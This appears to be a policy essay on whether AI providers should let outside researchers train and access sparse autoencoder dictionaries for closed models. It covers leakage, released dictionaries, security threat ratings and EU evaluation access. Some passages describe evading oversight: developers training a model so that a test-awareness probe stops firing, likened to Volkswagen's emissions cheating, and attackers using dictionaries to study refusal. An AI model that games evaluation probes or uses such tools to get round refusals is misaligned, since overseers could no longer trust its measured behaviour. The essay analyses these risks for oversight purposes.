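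Researchers could use an open model to test whether an SAE leaks its training text. They would write some unique passages, add half of them to the training text in varying numbers of copies, and keep the other half out. If the trained SAE reconstructed the activations of the included passages more accurately than those of the excluded ones, an attacker with access to activations could tell which passages it had trained on. The test should include training repeatedly on a small sample, since the savings that Koriagin and colleagues found depend on such repetition.

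### Training on a public corpus

The simplest remedy is for the researcher to choose a public corpus. The provider's private text then stays out of the training run, and the example passages come from documents the researcher already has. There is enough public text to do this, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained all its SAEs on the Common Pile alone, an openly licensed collection of about 8 terabytes. Public text can still contain personal details. Frikha and colleagues collected passages with email addresses for their probes from just 1% of the Pile, another public corpus.

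The remedy can fail for chat models if the corpus is ordinary web text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on a small Qwen chat model, found that SAEs trained on the Pile could not rebuild the refusal direction from a few interpretable latents. An SAE trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, rebuilt it more accurately and with fewer latents. Both datasets are public, so the problem was the kind of text, not a lack of private data.

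Web text sometimes works as training data for an SAE. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on pretraining data and applied it to the chat version of GPT-4o, and it still contained the latents that controlled malicious behaviour. They were looking for a character type that the model had probably learned in pretraining. Chatbot-style refusals are much rarer in web text, so an SAE trained on it has fewer chances to learn them.

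For the Gemma 3 chat models, McDougall and colleagues started with dictionaries trained on text like Gemma's pretraining data, then fine-tuned them on conversations. The prompts came from two public datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, and the Gemma models wrote the replies. A closed provider could likewise train dictionaries on public web text, then fine-tune them on public prompts and its own model's replies, which any customer could have obtained.

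*FaithfulSAE* (2025) trains SAEs on text that the model generates itself, using 100 to 150 million tokens per run. This would suit a provider that does not want to rely on an outside corpus. But the Enron experiment showed that a model can repeat private passages it has memorised, so the provider would have to filter the generated text before releasing examples from it.

A public corpus mainly loses coverage of how people use the model now. According to Anthropic, WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's real traffic. Old chatbot logs also contain few long coding sessions in which a model runs tools and reads their output. A researcher who wants latents for behaviour in those sessions would have to add transcripts to the training text. They could produce these by giving the closed model such tasks through its ordinary interface, without seeing any other user's work.

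## What labs have released and how security specialists rate the risk

Providers have published a good deal about the dictionaries they trained on their own closed models, but they seem never to have released the dictionaries themselves. Outsiders can download a dictionary's full parameters only when the model's weights are already public.

| Model | Who trained the dictionaries | What outsiders can get |
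|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | OpenAI | A paper, code and a web viewer |
| GPT-2 Small (open) | OpenAI | Full parameters, code and a web viewer |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (closed) | Anthropic | A paper and a feature browser |
| Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 (open) | Google DeepMind | Full parameters |
| DeepSeek R1 (open) | Goodfire | Full parameters |

OpenAI's choice is the easiest to see because its researchers trained dictionaries on an open and a closed model in the same project. *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) announced a full suite of dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, code for using them, and a viewer for latents from both models. It left out the parameters of the GPT-4 dictionary, which has 16 million latents, and gave no reason for doing so. Gao and colleagues specified layer 8 for GPT-2 Small, but for GPT-4 they said only that the layer was five-sixths of the way up. An exact layer number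 would have let readers estimate how many layers GPT-4 has, and the dictionary file would have revealed the model's width.

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published their findings on Claude 3 Sonnet with a browser for the latents, but withheld the model's size. The abstract of Templeton (2026), a version of the same paper posted two years later, still gives the dictionaries' location only as the model's "middle layer".

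Google built both Gemma Scope suites for open models, so it did not have to decide whether to release a closed model's dictionary. It has published results from probes on Gemini but seems to have released no Gemini dictionary. Goodfire could train dictionaries on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, because DeepSeek had released the weights. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so size alone does not explain the lack of similar outside work on GPT-4 or Claude.

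No release in 2025 or 2026 seems to break this pattern. OpenAI's researchers published findings from their GPT-4o dictionary, Anthropic's steering form offered some of Claude's features through an interface, and the enclave test of Gemini gave outsiders only the model's answers.

### What a viewer leaves out

A viewer shows passages that activate a latent but not how the latent responds to a new sentence, so an outsider often cannot tell whether a label is right. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Someone who saw only those passages might label it "stop". The label would fit every example, and they could discover the mistake only by running a phrase such as "bus stop" through the model.

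Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks and tested how well the best single latent could do each one. Only OpenAI can rerun this test on GPT-4, though anyone can rerun it on GPT-2 Small. When they ran the same experiment on both kinds of model, the results were qualitatively similar, but they ran some experiments on only one kind.

Labs may withhold the files because of their size as well as for secrecy. Even at the width of Llama-3.1 8B, a dictionary with 16 million latents would contain about 131 billion numbers and take up 262 gigabytes at 16 bits each. OpenAI thought a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features. At the same width, one billion latents would take up over 16 terabytes, which could be more than the frontier model's weights take up.

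### How a security taskforce rated access to internals

Security specialists have said little about dictionaries, but they have rated the kind of access that dictionary training needs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports the findings of a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Google supported the project, which held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including people from frontier labs.

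The taskforce rated how much each kind of access for outside evaluators of closed models would contribute to each threat. A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and an attack would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps meaningfully, and a low rating means it contributes little or only indirectly.

| Access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
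|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |

"Reading internals" covers activations, weights and architecture together. The high rating for theft makes sense for weights, since an attacker who can read them can copy them. The high rating for accidental exposure also depends partly on weights, because one of the two examples is a weight file in badly configured cloud storage. Weights can also leak through research access, as in another of the taskforce's cases. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

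The matrix has no entry for files derived from activations, such as dictionaries and probes. The closest entry is "interpretability data", which the taskforce thought an attacker might use to manipulate the model's behaviour. This entry appears under weaponisation, which is rated medium for this kind of access. To manipulate the model with a dictionary, an attacker would usually need write access as well.

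The matrix groups activations with weights, so a provider that followed it literally might treat a linear probe, an 8 KiB file computed from activations, as a high theft risk. Ordinary queries have only a medium rating, even though a competitor can use them to train an imitation of the model. Hurel and colleagues mention OpenAI's 2025 statement that DeepSeek may have done this.

Applying the taskforce's definitions to each kind of file separately would change the ratings. The ratings below are inferences from the evidence on weights and replacement models, not the taskforce's own.

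| What leaves the provider's boundary | Likely rating for theft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | High | The file is the model |
| Raw activations | Medium | They could help someone train an imitation |
| Transcoders for every layer | Medium | They approximate the MLPs, but a thief would still need attention layers and token tables |
| An SAE for one layer | Low | It reveals the width and some directions, but does none of the model's computation |
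| A linear probe | Low | It contains one direction |

The rating for transcoders is the least certain because nobody has measured how much a full suite would save a thief who wanted to train a comparable model. If it saved most of the training cost, the rating should be high.

Hurel and colleagues would probably not object to such a split. They call their ratings indicative and open to reclassification, and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They already distinguish partial access to selected activations from full access to weights when they describe types of access, but they give both the same rating in their matrix.

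Their recommended controls against theft, which include enclaves, session logs and environments that allow no exports, fit training inside the provider's boundary quite well. Under a strict ban on exports, a provider could still train a dictionary and answer questions about it, but could not hand over the dictionary file. They also recommend contracts that forbid "distillation-style" data logging. A provider that ran an encoding service would have to word that clause carefully, because researchers would need to keep the lists of active latents.

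### Access levels and the EU code

Charnock and colleagues sort outside evaluators' access into three levels by depth and match these levels to three standards for "appropriate" access in the EU code of practice.

| Level | Access to the model | Matching standard in the code |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training, and the model's written reasoning | Best practice |
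| AL2 | Also log-probabilities, fine-tuning and control over sampling | State of the art |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and fine-tuning with a custom loss | More innovative methods |

Each level also includes more information about how the provider built and tested the model. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach for frontier companies today. They suggest AL3 for models with large jumps in capability, or where privacy-preserving tools can support it.

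A commissioned dictionary does not fit neatly into this scheme, because the training code needs full access to activations, which belongs to AL3, but the researcher may see none of them. Charnock and colleagues associate AL3 with security risks that include reverse-engineering of the model's parameters. They say the provider can reduce these risks by keeping the parameters on its own servers and offering access through an interface. Training a dictionary inside the provider's boundary goes further by keeping the raw activations there too.

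The code is unlikely to make providers offer this soon. It defines best practice as what providers accept as the best way to assess and reduce serious risks. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. As long as no provider offers such access, it does not count as best practice, so providers can meet that standard without it. The private access to weights that Trask and colleagues report does little to change what other providers consider normal.

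The code mentions activations and gradients among the kinds of access that evaluation teams may need. The list applies to both a provider's own teams and qualified outside evaluators, although the provider must also consider the security risks. The European Commission says the chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The chapter covers evaluations of systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, so a university group studying how Claude represents grammar could not rely on it.

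Time is another obstacle. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. A provider could probably train a small dictionary in a week, but researchers would then have little time to label its latents, compare it with a second dictionary and test their findings.

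### What researchers need to keep private

Most discussion of secure access concerns the provider's secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators have secrets too, and that current arrangements protect them poorly. They define the problem with sets. Let P_M be the information the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E the information the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same sets with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists when

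P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

In words, each side needs something that the other wants to hide.

Suppose a researcher wants a probe that detects when a model represents its input as a test. The researcher needs something derived from the provider's activations, and evidence that the provider used the right model. The provider wants to inspect the training examples to check that they serve no other purpose. But a provider that sees the examples could train its model until the probe no longer reacts to them, without improving the model's behavior. Training the probe inside the provider's systems protects the activations but still exposes the examples to the provider.

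Bucknall and colleagues compare this risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software used readings such as steering wheel position and speed to detect an official test, then changed how the car's emission controls worked. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when evaluators are using its model.

Dictionaries usually pose less of a confidentiality problem than probes. Training one on public text reveals little beyond the researcher's interest in a certain layer or topic. The problem arises later, when the researcher sends confidential test transcripts to the provider's encoding service.

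Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a neutral intermediary could see both sides' material and tell each side only what it needs to know. When a researcher trains a dictionary, the intermediary could check the training text on the provider's behalf and the model's identity on the researcher's. This requires no new technology, but the provider would have to give up some control and both sides would have to trust the same organisation. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest giving each version of a model an arbitrary identifier, so evaluators can confirm which version they tested without learning how it works.

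Keeping methods secret from the provider can also make outside research less effective. After one outside evaluation, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the methods. A provider's engineers could probably help with dictionary training too, because they know which layers behave oddly and which kinds of text the model rarely sees.

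### Arguments for equal access

A provider's own researchers can currently train a dictionary, choose which latents to write about and publish the results, while nobody outside can check what they left out. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside access makes it harder for developers to pick only favourable results. Outside evaluators may also notice problems that the developer's staff have missed.

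Bucknall and colleagues add that evaluators have almost no bargaining power under voluntary agreements, because a provider that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse them without consequence. Such agreements also favour evaluators who already know people at the company, and these evaluators may be the least inclined to publish unwelcome findings. Hurel and colleagues cite a related warning that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research".

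The main argument for giving outsiders less access than employees is that outsiders pose additional risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several companies could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. An employer can also monitor its staff's machines and dismiss people who break the rules. These are good reasons to give outsiders different tools, but weaker reasons to keep them from answering the same research questions. A researcher who can choose a dictionary's layer and training text, and then query it through an interface, can check many of the provider's findings without having any of its files.

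### Why a provider might still refuse

Providers have reasonable grounds for caution. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better model designs, halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Even a slightly better architecture than competitors have can therefore be worth a lot of money. OpenAI left architectural details out of its GPT-4 technical report because of "the competitive landscape". The same concern may explain why it withheld the GPT-4 dictionary, though it has not said so. The case for guarding activations is less clear. Bucknall and colleagues say owners have a reason to guard them to the extent that someone could use them to reconstruct the model.

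Reviewing requests also takes time from a small group of people. Charnock and colleagues note that few of a company's staff may know how to set up safeguards for outside access, and that those who do may be busy with other work. Hurel and colleagues assign every technical measure in their list of controls to the developer.

The computing time required is a weak reason to refuse a small job but a better reason to refuse a large one. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token and one GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second. Running half the model over 20 million tokens takes about 1.4 GPU-hours, and training a 16k dictionary on the resulting activations takes roughly another hour. Training a dictionary as large as OpenAI's for GPT-4, on the same 40 billion tokens, would take about 26,000 GPU-hours, even if the hypothetical model's activations were only 4,096 wide. Software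 that skips inactive latents would reduce this considerably.

Uncertainty may be the strongest reason of all. A provider that thinks only of its own interests should approve a project if

b > c + pL

where b is the project's value to the provider, c is the cost of review and computing, p is the added chance of a serious leak and L is the loss from one. Suppose b is $200,000, c is $50,000 and L is $1 billion. Approval then makes sense only if p is below 0.00015, or about one in 6,700. No public experiment can show whether the true figure is above or below that. Refusing costs the provider at most the $150,000 it might have gained, and much of the project's value may go to other people, who have no say in the decision.

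### Where practice is more cautious than the evidence

Providers have the least reason to withhold probes and small single-layer SAEs trained on public text. They may still want to hide the width of a new model, which an SAE would reveal. That secret matters less over time, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet are both more than two years old. OpenAI or Anthropic may have a stronger reason to withhold if its current models use similar dimensions, but neither has made that argument in its announcements.

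Providers also seem too cautious about work that requires no export of parameters. A provider could test a researcher's label on new sentences, or report how many latents reappear in a second dictionary, and reveal far less than a viewer with millions of latents already does. These requests mainly take staff time, so a provider could reasonably limit their number, but it has less reason to refuse all of them on security grounds.

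There is too little evidence to fault providers for withholding complete sets of transcoders, because nobody knows how much these would help a competitor train a model. Nor is there enough to fault them for withholding the combination of a dictionary for a current chat model and an open encoding service, since attackers could use the two together to study how prompts affect refusal. A provider that trained its dictionary on private conversations would have a further reason to withhold it, since the dictionary might have memorised some of the text.
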